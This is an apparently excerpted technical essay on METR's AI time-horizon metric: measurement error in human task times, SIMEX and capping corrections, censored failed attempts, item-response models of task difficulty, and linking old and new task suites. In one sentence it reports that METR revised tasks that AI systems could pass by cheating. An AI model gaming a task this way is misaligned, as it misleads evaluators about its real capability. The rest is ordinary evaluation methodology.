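METR gives its paid professionals roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate if no attempt succeeded. Some times also come from the test runs METR uses to check that a task works. For the 2025 suite, Kwa and colleagues had human times for 148 tasks and used researchers' estimates for 21.

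Measured times are much rarer among long tasks. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite.

Cost is the main obstacle to measuring how long tasks take people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

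The estimates can be inconsistent. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes METR's dataset for listing the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

### How large the errors are

METR estimated the size of these errors in its March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices. For measured times, it compared successful attempts by different people at the same task. It assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor whose natural logarithm is normally distributed. The estimated standard deviation of that logarithm was 0.78, which means that 80% of single attempts take between about a third of the true length and three times it.

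To gauge the error in estimated times, METR compared estimates with later measurements on tasks that had both. The natural log of their ratio had a standard deviation of 1.05, so 80% of estimates fall within a factor of about 4 of the true length.

Averaging n successful attempts reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.78/√n. The 80% range is a factor of about 2 for two attempts and 1.6 for four.

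The factor of 4 for estimates is probably optimistic for the longest tasks. METR could calculate it only from tasks that somebody had completed, and most of the long tasks have no measured time.

### Why errors raise the highest thresholds

Errors in the human times make the longest recorded times too long on average, even when overestimates and underestimates are equally common. Truly long tasks are scarce, so many of the tasks recorded as very long can be shorter tasks whose times were overestimated. A strong system passes many of these mislabelled tasks, and the fit counts them as longer than they really are.

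The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a large suite in which both the true log lengths and the errors follow normal distributions. Let m be the average log length, V the variance of the true log lengths, and v the variance of the errors. For a task with recorded log length w, the true log length is on average

m + k(w − m), where k = V/(V + v)

Since k is less than 1, the true length is usually closer to the middle of the suite than the recorded one. The fitted curve crosses 50% where this average equals the log of the true threshold h, so the log of the fitted threshold is

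m + (log h − m)/k

Dividing by k raises thresholds that are above the middle of the suite and lowers those below it. The errors also flatten the curve, because tasks with the same recorded time differ in true length.

Suppose the true lengths centre on 32 minutes with a standard deviation of 3 doublings, and every recorded time is an estimate whose error has METR's standard deviation of 1.05, or about 1.5 doublings. Then k is about 0.8, and a task recorded at 17 hours would have a true length of about 8.4 hours on average. For systems with a true slope of 0.6 per doubling, the fitted slope would be about 0.43, and the thresholds would change as follows.

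| True 50% threshold | Fitted 50% threshold | True 80% threshold | Fitted 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 48 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 32 minutes | 32 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 256 minutes | 435 minutes | 52 minutes | 47 minutes |

The strongest system's 50% threshold rises by 70%, while its 80% threshold hardly changes. The flatter curve lowers the 80% threshold, but the higher 50% threshold nearly offsets this. METR similarly found that errors in the human times made little difference to 50% thresholds for systems before Claude Opus 4.5, but consistently lowered 80% thresholds.

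### Removing the errors with SIMEX

Nobody knows the true task lengths, so the model can't be refit to them. SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", works around this by adding controlled amounts of error to the data. METR applied it in four steps.

1. It set the size of the existing errors, using a standard deviation of 0.78/√n for tasks with n successful attempts and 1.05 for estimated tasks. It left the few-second SWAA tasks alone, because they make almost no difference to strong systems.
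2. It multiplied the recorded times by further random errors. The variance of these errors was λ times the existing variance, so λ = 1 adds as much variance as the data already contain. METR made 200 such datasets for each value of λ.
3. It refitted the success curve to each dataset and modelled the ratio of the new threshold to the original one as exp(gλ), where g is the growth rate.
4. It set λ to −1, which corresponds to removing the existing errors, and so multiplied the original threshold by exp(−g).

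In the invented suite above, the strongest system has a fitted threshold of 435 minutes. Adding the same amount of error again raises it to 739 minutes, a factor of 1.7. Dividing 435 by 1.7 gives the true threshold, 256 minutes. The correction is exact because, with normal distributions, the log threshold rises linearly with λ, as METR's formula assumes.

SIMEX also requires the analyst to know how large the errors are. If the analyst assumed a standard deviation of 0.78 when the true one was 1.05, SIMEX would give 325 minutes instead of 256. Real suites also depart from the normal distribution, especially among the longest tasks, of which METR's suite has only a few.

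For Claude Opus 4.6, SIMEX reduced the 50% threshold by 36%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The 80% threshold rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

Error in the data makes the results very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as it thinks the data already contain, the central 95% of results ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Undoing a 150% increase takes a 60% cut, and METR says it can't rule out that removing the existing error would reduce the results by anywhere from zero to 60%.

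The correction also brought the estimates from METR's statistical models closer together. For Opus 4.6, the shared-slope estimate had been well below the separate-slope one, but after the correction it was 7 hours 51 minutes, and the Weibull estimate was 6 hours 49 minutes. This suggests much of the disagreement between curves came from how strongly each responds to errors in the human times. All of these estimates assume the same error sizes, so their agreement doesn't make 7 or 8 hours a precise answer.

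### Capping the longest times

METR also tried a much simpler correction, lowering every human time above eight hours to exactly eight. It chose eight because it had good reason to think several tasks really take at least that long. The cap reduced recent systems' 50% thresholds by 10 to 15% and had less effect on older systems and on 80% thresholds.

Under the eight-hour cap, some systems still had 50% thresholds above eight hours. METR concluded that wild overestimates of how long the longest tasks take were not responsible for the high thresholds. This is reasonable because a system's threshold can exceed the cap only if its fitted chance of success on tasks at the cap is still above 50%. But the capped data contain no tasks beyond eight hours, so they support a claim of "longer than eight hours" much better than a specific figure such as ten.

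A cap changes only the recorded times above it, so a two-hour task recorded as six hours stays wrong. It also shortens the time for any task that truly takes 20 hours. The effect of the errors could therefore be larger or smaller than the 10 to 15% reduction.

### Failed human attempts

Both of these corrections lower the top thresholds, but counting the human attempts that METR leaves out raises them. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. METR calculates a task's time from only the successful attempts, so it leaves out nearly half of the data.

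If a person works for eight hours without finishing, the attempt doesn't give the time that person needed, but it does suggest that the time was more than eight hours. Statisticians call such data censored. Survival analysis includes them by maximising

Σ log f(t) + Σ log P(T > c)

The first sum covers the successes, where f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t. The second covers the failures, where P(T > c) is the probability of needing longer than c, the time when the person stopped.

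Suppose two people finish a task in four and six hours, and two others stop after eight hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the two finishing times is 4.9 hours. With METR's standard deviation of 0.78, the censored fit gives 8.7 hours. If all four had stopped after eight hours, the fit would have no finite answer, because raising the estimate would always make the four failures more probable. The same problem arises when an AI system passes every task, and the analyst again needs outside information, such as an expert's estimate.

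Dropping failures also hides how much a task's completion time varies from person to person. The task contributor gives the example of one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100. If both tasks have measured times, the times will be about the same, presumably because hardly anyone keeps working for 50 hours.

In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR defended its choice not to treat an attempt that failed after X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours. It explained that people often failed for irrelevant reasons and that counting failures this way would increase the measured lengths. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports a related concern, that participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks, but argues that the human data are still worth using.

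The strength of METR's reason for dropping an attempt depends on what went wrong. If someone leaves after three hours because of a family emergency, the task would still have taken that person more than three hours, and survival analysis handles the attempt correctly. Dropping it biases the measured time downwards, because an interruption is more likely to cut off a slow attempt than a fast one. METR's reason is stronger when a person misread the instructions or lacked a skill the task required, because survival analysis would treat that person as a slow worker and overestimate how long the task takes someone qualified.

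### The November 2026 reanalysis

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests these choices most directly, carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the thresholds and the doubling time. Counting failed attempts raised the thresholds by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, which is small compared with the uncertainty that already comes from the choice of tasks. Moss had already acknowledged in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that treating human times as known makes the intervals too narrow.

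Counting failures raises the threshold and SIMEX lowers it, so the two corrections partly cancel. If both applied in full to Opus 4.6, multiplying them would give a threshold between about 9.8 and 11.2 hours, not far below the original 12. This is only a rough estimate because the corrections may overlap. A proper estimate needs a single model that includes both failed attempts and measurement errors. Until someone fits that model, applying just one correction could be more misleading than applying neither.

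A shared error in the human times has a much larger effect, because if every recorded time is twice as long as it should be, every fitted threshold is too. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moves thresholds by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The choice of people to time can produce shifts this large or larger. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code on a small set of real issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a threshold of 12 contractor hours could correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's work. METR recommends reading its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would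 need.

### Why the doubling time barely moves

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor moves every point on METR's logarithmic chart up or down by the same distance, so the slope of the trend doesn't change. Random errors change the slope when they raise the strongest systems' thresholds more than the others', but the effect is small compared with the chart's wide range.

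Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time much. ErnestScribbler identified a possible error of this kind, which can't be checked with the available data. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, and their speed would make those tasks look too short relative to the easy ones. AI systems would then have progressed faster than the chart shows. Counting only successful attempts can have the same effect even if METR assigns people to tasks at random, since the people who finish a very hard task are probably the faster ones.

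Over the full chart, the effect is likely to be limited. METR points out that its tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If the people who attempted the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted the shortest, with the gap growing steadily in between, the true range would be 14.3 doublings and the true doubling time would be about 7% shorter than measured.

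Recent trends are more sensitive to errors in task times. The threshold rose by only 3.6 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about one hour, to Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. If the whole factor of two arose within that range, the true rise would be 4.6 doublings and the true doubling time 22% shorter. Errors in the researchers' estimates could distort the recent trend in either direction. METR's Tom Cunningham has noted that most of the longer tasks lack measured times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

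### What to record for each task

ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. A suite builder can avoid such gaps by keeping the following records.

- Every human attempt, successful or not, with the working time, the final score and the score required to pass.
- The reason each failed attempt ended. Running out of time, giving up, submitting a wrong answer and losing a session to a software fault call for different treatment in a survival analysis.
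- The time limit, the pay and any bonus for finishing, which affect how long people persist.
- An anonymous code for each person, with their relevant experience and how the builder assigned them to the task. If the same people attempt both easy and hard tasks, an analyst can separate fast people from short tasks.
- How well each person knew the codebase or subject beforehand.
- An expert's estimate with a low and a high value, written before anyone attempts the task. The builder should keep it after measured times arrive, because only tasks with both can show how accurate the estimates are. Combining an estimate with one successful attempt also narrows the 80% range from a factor of about 2.7 to 2.2, on METR's figures.
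- The source of the human time used in the fit, whether a measurement, an estimate or a test run, along with the number of successful attempts behind it.
- Every change to the task or its human time, with the date and the old value. METR revised the human times of 26 tasks in its January 2026 update, and an analyst needs both versions to tell how much of a change in a threshold came from the revision.

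## Estimating how hard each task is for AI systems

The time a task takes humans, even when measured perfectly, can be a poor guide to how hard the task is for an AI system. METR found that thresholds for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, partly because AI systems perceive screens poorly. In its March analysis, METR (2026) called human time a "very imperfect proxy" for difficulty and ranked this problem and the choice of tasks among the biggest sources of uncertainty in its estimates.

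An analyst can estimate each task's difficulty from the AI systems' own results, as test scorers do with exam questions, instead of setting it by how long the task takes humans. Human time still helps predict difficulty. If strong systems keep failing a task that takes humans 20 minutes, its estimated difficulty rises, and another failure on it does little to lower a system's estimated ability.

### From results to difficulty to time

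Difficulties estimated this way have no natural unit, so the analyst needs to convert them back into minutes and hours. Nguyen and Fithian describe the process in three steps.

1. Estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every system together, from the passes and failures.
2. Fit a curve that predicts difficulty from human time.
3. For each system, find the difficulty at which it has an even chance of success. The human time at which the curve reaches that difficulty is the 50% threshold.

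For the second step, METR's standard fit assumes that a task's difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, with no scatter around that line.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar process using METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. It used a two-parameter IRT model, which gives each task a slope as well as a difficulty. On METR's tasks, a linear fit between estimated difficulty and the log of human completion time had an R² of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time.

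Liu and colleagues then used the line to predict human times for Cybench, a set of hacking competition challenges, using only AI results. For 92% of the tasks, the prediction was within a factor of two of the recorded human time. A cruder method, which ranks tasks by the share of systems that passed them, predicted times that were much too short because it doesn't account for how strong those systems were. The IRT model's difficulty estimates also changed little when more data was missing. Only about half of the possible pairs of system and task had a result, and when they removed half of those results, the new estimates still had a correlation of 0.97 with the original ones.

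However, a straight line can have a high R² over the whole range and still fit poorly in parts of it. Nguyen and Fithian's models allow the line to bend.

### Nguyen and Fithian's two models

Their first model keeps one slope for all systems, as in METR's best-predicting fit, but replaces log human time with a curve f:

log(p/(1−p)) = θ − s f(log₂ t)

Here θ is the system's ability and s is the shared slope. The curve f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, and it cannot fall as tasks get longer. To fix its scale, Nguyen and Fithian set f equal to log₂ t for the shortest and longest tasks. If f equaled log₂ t for every task, the model would be METR's shared-slope fit.

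The first model still treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. The second gives each task its own difficulty d:

log(p/(1−p)) = θ − s d

d = f(log₂ t) + u + e

The term u is a shift shared by every task in a family, and e is a further shift for the individual task. Both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with spreads that can change with human time. If crosswords are harder for AI systems to build than expected from their human times, u is positive for the crossword family. The shared shift replaces METR's practice of giving less weight to tasks from large families. The second model also allows one system's repeated attempts at a task to be correlated, so six failures on the same task are weaker evidence than six failures on different tasks.

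Each task's difficulty, d, is unobserved, so the fitting algorithm estimates the difficulties using the current curve, refits the curve to those estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

Nguyen and Fithian average the chance of success over all the difficulties that a new task of length t might have. Their threshold is the length at which this average equals 50%.

### Testing the models on tasks left out of the fit

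Nguyen and Fithian tested both models on the same data and five-way split of task families that they used to compare shared and separate slopes. They scored the predictions with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities.

Both models had better average scores than the shared-slope fit on all 12 measures. The first model differs from that fit only in letting the curve bend, so the bend alone improves the predictions. Carrying out the three steps separately, with a Rasch model for the first and a spline for the second, did nearly as well.

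METR had earlier tried a monotone spline, but it did not improve on the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each system. One system has too few results to show reliably where the curve bends, while a shared spline uses the results of all 26 systems.

Much of the improvement came from systems with thresholds between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new 50% thresholds fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual systems, the difference in scores is too uncertain to show which method is better, so the evidence for the new models comes mainly from the results pooled across systems.

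For the strongest systems, the two new models and the shared-slope fit give nearly the same success curves. Better estimates of difficulty therefore do little to establish how capable the newest systems are, which is the hardest question to answer with METR's current suite.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Elsewhere the curve is close to a straight line.

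This means that tenfold increases in a threshold can require different gains in ability, even though METR's chart shows them as equal steps. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 per doubling of human time in the flat stretch and by 1 per doubling beyond it, with a shared slope of 0.6. Raising a threshold from 3 minutes to 30 then requires ability to rise by about 0.4, which multiplies the odds of success on every task by 1.5. Raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a rise of about 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.3.

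A flat curve also makes thresholds less precise. In the same example, an error of 0.3 in a system's estimated ability would change its threshold by a factor of 1.4 on the steep part of the curve, but by a factor of 5.7 if the threshold stayed within the flat stretch. This helps explain why the new estimates differ most from METR's for systems in that range.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest two charts for finding such problems. One plots each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, together with the fitted curve. The other plots each system's predicted chance of success against its release date, with a separate line for each of several task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. When human time predicts difficulty well, these lines are far apart. On METR's suite they are mostly well separated, but the 4-minute and 15-minute lines are close together.

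These charts show two things an analyst needs to know: whether human time predicts difficulty at all, and whether equal ratios of human time mean equal increases in difficulty. For METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall, but equal ratios correspond poorly to equal increases in difficulty. For video-understanding tasks, METR found little correlation between human time and AI success.

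The flat stretch is a feature of METR's tasks and may not apply to software work in general. Another suite with a different mix of short tasks could have a flat stretch elsewhere or none.

### What METR's chart measures

If the true curve bends, METR's straight-line fit should distort its chart. Nguyen and Fithian found that the published thresholds still track AI systems' abilities, as estimated by their second model. They rescaled these abilities to minutes, choosing the two constants that best matched METR's thresholds on a logarithmic scale. The rescaled abilities matched the published thresholds with an R² of 0.996, and were visibly closer to them than the second model's own thresholds were.

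They say this is because a system's ability depends on its results on every task, while the flat stretch covers only part of the suite. The straight-line fit therefore gives almost the same abilities as the bent one. The two fits convert ability into minutes differently, which matters mainly between 2 and 30 minutes.

An R² this high is easier to reach when thresholds range from minutes to many hours, so it is weak evidence on its own. The comparison with the model's own thresholds is stronger evidence, and it suggests that METR's chart spaces systems by their overall ability on the suite and that the labels in minutes are less accurate in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian argue that such an estimate should not be called a time horizon if the curve bends, though it may still be a useful measure of capability.

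Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, observes that the measured threshold is roughly exponential in a system's total score on METR's tasks. Lewis also warns against treating capability as proportional to hours. If it were, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5, at just under 5 hours, to Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12, would be larger than all the progress before it.

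### Typical tasks and randomly drawn tasks

The scatter of difficulties around the curve matters most for 80% thresholds. Jonas Moss estimated the size of this scatter in a Bayesian analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Like Liu and colleagues, Moss used a two-parameter IRT model, with difficulties scattered around a straight line in log human time. Moss also tied abilities to release dates to compare growth trends.

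Difficulty varied widely among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, so a 10-minute task at that level is as hard as an average 47-minute one. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20.

An 80% threshold can therefore mean either the length at which a system has an 80% chance of passing a task of typical difficulty for that length, or the length at which it would pass 80% of random tasks of that length. The second is more useful for deciding whether to give the system work of a certain length, because the person deciding usually won't know in advance which tasks are hard.

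For example, suppose that at every length, a third of tasks are typical, a third are as easy as typical tasks one-eighth as long, and a third are as hard as typical tasks eight times as long. The system has a 50% threshold of 8 hours, and the logit of its success probability falls by 1 each time a typical task's length doubles.

| Human time | Easy third | Typical third | Hard third | Random task |
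|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 184 minutes | 99% | 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 67 minutes | 99.7% | 94% | 46% | 80% |

The 80% threshold is 184 minutes for a typical task but only 67 minutes for a random one. On 184-minute tasks, the system's success rate is 80% for a typical task, 99% for the easy third and 17% for the hard third. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because a rate of 80% can rise by at most 20 points. At 50%, the rate can rise as much as it can fall, so the two thresholds agree if easy and hard tasks are spread evenly around the typical one.

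Moss argued that METR overstates 80% thresholds by roughly a factor of ten because it reports something close to the threshold for typical tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported 15 minutes, while Moss's model gave 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one.

A METR researcher replied in the comments on Moss's post that METR's method produces something closer to the threshold for random tasks. Near one hour, for example, METR's fit includes every attempt on every task of about that length, easy or hard. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so it can't directly produce a threshold for typical tasks.

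The example above supports the reply. A logistic curve with a 50% threshold of 8 hours and a slope of 0.49 gives success rates of 80% at 67 minutes and 66% at 184 minutes, almost the same as those on random tasks. Fitting a single curve to all the results accounts for the mix of difficulties by making the slope shallower, here 0.49 instead of 1.

Moss accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as the threshold for typical tasks, but doubted that it matched the threshold for random tasks either, since METR doesn't explicitly average over difficulties. How close METR's figure is to the random-task threshold depends on how well a logistic curve fits the averaged success rates. It fits well in this example, but could fit worse with a more uneven mix of tasks.

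The exchange did not explain why Moss's thresholds for random tasks were so low. For a leading system that the METR researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated thresholds of about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR estimated 42 minutes. If all tasks had the same slope and their difficulties were normally distributed, a standard deviation equal to a factor of 4.7 could shorten the 80% threshold by a factor of at most about 3.7, but Moss's two thresholds differ by a factor of about 22. Other parts of the model presumably account for the rest, perhaps tasks with very shallow slopes, which a system can fail even when they are short.

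Errors in the human times may also contribute. A statistician who works with METR pointed out that Moss's model uses one measure of scatter for all tasks, including those whose human times are only estimates. A task with a wrong estimate then looks unusually easy or hard. The statistician had built a separate Bayesian model that calculates thresholds only for tasks with measured times. Its 80% thresholds for recent leading systems, which were also for random tasks, were about twice METR's.

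Estimates of the same quantity therefore range from about an eighth of METR's figure to about twice that figure. Moss's reason for dividing METR's 80% thresholds by ten is unsound, but these thresholds depend heavily on how the analyst separates real differences in difficulty from errors in the human times.

### Tasks that no system has solved

We can estimate a task's difficulty from results only if they include both passes and failures. As in test scoring, maximum likelihood would assign infinite difficulty to a task that every system fails.

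Nguyen and Fithian's second model avoids this because it has a prior for each task's difficulty, based on the fitted curve and the scatter around it. The failures make low difficulties less likely, but only the prior limits how high the difficulty can be.

Suppose the strongest system has a 50% threshold of 8 hours and fails its one attempt at a 32-hour task that no other system has solved. This example uses a slope of 1 per doubling and Moss's scatter, and it leaves out the weaker systems because their failures barely change the estimate. Before the attempt, the best estimate is that the task is as hard as an average 32-hour task. After the failure, the best estimate is that it is as hard as an average task of about 52 hours.

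Suppose the curve were much steeper beyond 8 hours, so that 32-hour tasks were as hard as 512-hour tasks would be under the first curve. The same failure would then give an estimated difficulty of about 540 hours on the original scale, ten times the estimate under the first curve, because of the assumed curve alone. If a later system passes the task, its estimated ability will also depend on that assumption.

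On the chart of difficulty against human time, the estimates for unsolved tasks will usually lie near the curve because the prior puts them there, so they are not evidence that the curve is right. An analyst should mark these tasks on the chart and show how far their estimated difficulties move when the prior changes.

Liu and colleagues instead left out every Cybench task that no system had solved, because difficulty estimates for those tasks would be unreliable. This is sensible when the goal is to predict human times, but it removes the hardest tasks, which are the most useful for measuring future systems. Their success in predicting Cybench times therefore applies only to tasks that at least one system had solved.

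A perfect score would still make a system's estimated ability infinite in Nguyen and Fithian's second model, which has a prior for difficulties but none for abilities. Even if the ability were known, the analyst would need to extend the curve f beyond the longest task to convert that ability into hours.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship to continue beyond 30 hours. The curve could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and a small gain in ability could then raise a threshold from two days to two weeks. It could also become steeper, in which case a large gain might barely move the threshold. Finding out requires longer tasks that some systems pass and others fail.

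## Adding harder tasks and keeping one scale

Estimating the threshold of a system that solves nearly every task requires tasks close to that threshold, and no estimator can make up for a lack of them. But adding tasks changes the test, so thresholds from the old and new suites are comparable only if both suites measure on the same scale.

### Where new tasks help most

Each task contributes P(1−P) to the test information, where P is the system's chance of passing. With a slope of 0.6, a task two doublings longer or shorter than the threshold contributes 71% as much as one at the threshold.

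That figure treats the slope s as known. If the same results must also determine the slope, the standard error of the log threshold, in doublings, becomes

1/(s√(S₀ − S₁²/S₂))

where

S₀ = Σ P(1−P), S₁ = Σ u P(1−P), S₂ = Σ u² P(1−P)

and u is the number of doublings by which a task is shorter than the threshold, with a minus sign if it is longer. S₀ is the test information from before, and the term subtracted from it is the cost of not knowing the slope. The cost is zero when the informative tasks balance on either side of the threshold, and it is large when they all lie on one side.

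Suppose a system has a true threshold of 34 hours and a slope of 0.6, and is tested on the ten tasks of the running example, the longest of which takes 8.5 hours. The table shows the effect of adding four tasks. The standard errors are rough with so few tasks, but good enough for comparing designs.

| Length of the four added tasks | Standard error, slope known (doublings) | Standard error, slope estimated (doublings) |
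|---|---|---|
| none added | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 4 minutes | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 8.5 hours | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 34 hours | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 137 hours | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 546 hours | 1.9 | 1.9 |

More 8.5-hour tasks help much less when the slope is unknown. This system passes 77% of such tasks, as would a system with a 17-hour threshold and a slope of 1.2 or one with a 137-hour threshold and a slope of 0.3. On 137-hour tasks, the three systems would pass 23%, 3% and 50% respectively, so results on longer tasks can distinguish them.

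The results also need to include a few failures below the 34-hour threshold and a few passes above it, because a clean split there would leave the slope unknown again.

The threshold isn't known before the test, and it rises quickly as new systems come out. Cotra points out that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated threshold more than twice as high. If new tasks are aimed at today's best system, the next system may be able to solve most of them by the time they are finished. Making tasks too hard does fairly little harm at a slope of 0.6, since even tasks 16 times as long as the threshold cut the standard error to 1.9 doublings. At a slope of 1.2, the system would fail almost all of those tasks, so they would improve the estimate very little.

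### Linking two versions of a test

Testing organisations regularly replace their questions, so they have standard methods, called linking, for putting two versions of an exam on one scale. In one design, some questions appear in both versions, and in another, the same people take both.

Suppose an analyst fits a Rasch model separately to an old and a new task suite that share four tasks. The Rasch scale has no natural zero, so the shared tasks' difficulties can differ by a constant between the two fits. These tasks have difficulties of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on the old scale and −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5 on the new one. Each difficulty is 2 higher on the old scale, so adding 2 to each ability estimated on the new suite converts it to the old scale.

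Suppose the solution to the hardest shared task has leaked onto the web, and newer systems learned it in training. The task's estimated difficulty falls by 3 logits to −3.5. The average difference rises to 2.75, and the conversion overstates every ability on the new suite by 0.75. With a slope of 0.6, that is an error of 1.25 doublings, so every new threshold is 2.4 times as long as it should be, even for systems that never saw the solution.

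A shared task can also become easier or harder without a leak, for example when a software library it depends on changes or someone rewrites its instructions. In each case, the analyst can compare the shared tasks' differences one by one and drop any task whose difference doesn't match the rest. Here three tasks differ by 2 and one by 5, so the changed task is easy to spot. With only one or two shared tasks, the analyst couldn't tell which had changed.

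AI systems have one advantage over students as common respondents, because a system with fixed weights doesn't learn between sittings. But companies withdraw old systems, and results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a system its tools and manages its steps.

### METR's January 2026 suite

METR's scale has an outside anchor because both of its suites measure difficulty in human time. The suites still need linking because human time doesn't fully capture difficulty, so a new mix of tasks can change a system's threshold even when the system and the human times stay the same.

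In its January update, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks, added 73 and revised 53 of those it kept, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that systems could pass by cheating. That left 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new total of 228. METR also switched from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

Adding long tasks narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, as the theory predicts. When the number of tasks of eight hours or more increased from 14 to 31, the upper confidence limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate, and the interval went from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours.

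METR re-ran 14 of its 33 systems on the new suite, and its comparison of old and new thresholds includes seven with both.

| System | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
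| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The weakest systems went down and the others went up, so the new scale is stretched rather than shifted. A simple way to link scales like these is to match the average and standard deviation of the common respondents' log thresholds. For these seven systems that gives

log₂ new = 5.60 + 1.27 (log₂ old − 5.66)

with thresholds in minutes. Thresholds below about an hour shrink and longer ones grow, which also shortens the estimated doubling time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 minutes on the old suite and has no new estimate in the comparison, and the formula converts its threshold to about 149. It's a rough conversion. The same formula gives Opus 4.5 about 446 minutes, when its measured figure on the new suite was 320.

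The switch from Vivaria to Inspect explains little of this. METR ran five systems on the old tasks in both, and the thresholds moved in both directions, with GPT-4o's falling from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rising from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, possibly because its prompts suited them better. On the new tasks, three systems had nearly the same thresholds in Vivaria and Inspect.

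METR concluded that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it considered a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria, and that the improvement to the suite was worth this change. It also noted that most new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals. This is a weak test because those intervals allow for an entirely new draw of tasks, while the two suites overlap heavily. A stronger test would use only the 102 unchanged tasks and the systems that attempted both suites. If those systems' thresholds still moved, something other than the new tasks would be the cause.

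The early end of the chart has no such link. METR couldn't easily re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which need a different scaffold, so it joined the old estimates for those models to the new ones.

The gain in precision did not last either. An online critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate systems whose abilities obviously differ. The January suite narrowed the intervals for Opus 4.5, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described that suite as nearly saturated.

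### The November 2026 tasks

In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues raised the ceiling again by adding much longer tasks. They also added open-ended work, which fits the old scale much less easily. In one task, according to Newsroom America, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

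If the pass mark were "useful", every system would have failed the evaluation-design task, and the results would place them all below the floor without ranking them. METR's graders used finer categories, rating newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and systems from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Graded scores can therefore show progress where a strict pass mark would show only failures. But the categories depend on the graders' standards, and the steps between them don't correspond to a set number of doublings of human time.

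Adding longer tasks of the same checkable kind to a suite keeps the scale but narrows what it measures. OpenAI has reported that its systems do worse on real work its employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. A single threshold fitted to both kinds of task would depend on the proportion of each that the suite's builder chose. I would report them separately, with a threshold for the checkable tasks and graded results for the real work.

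### The Epoch Capabilities Index

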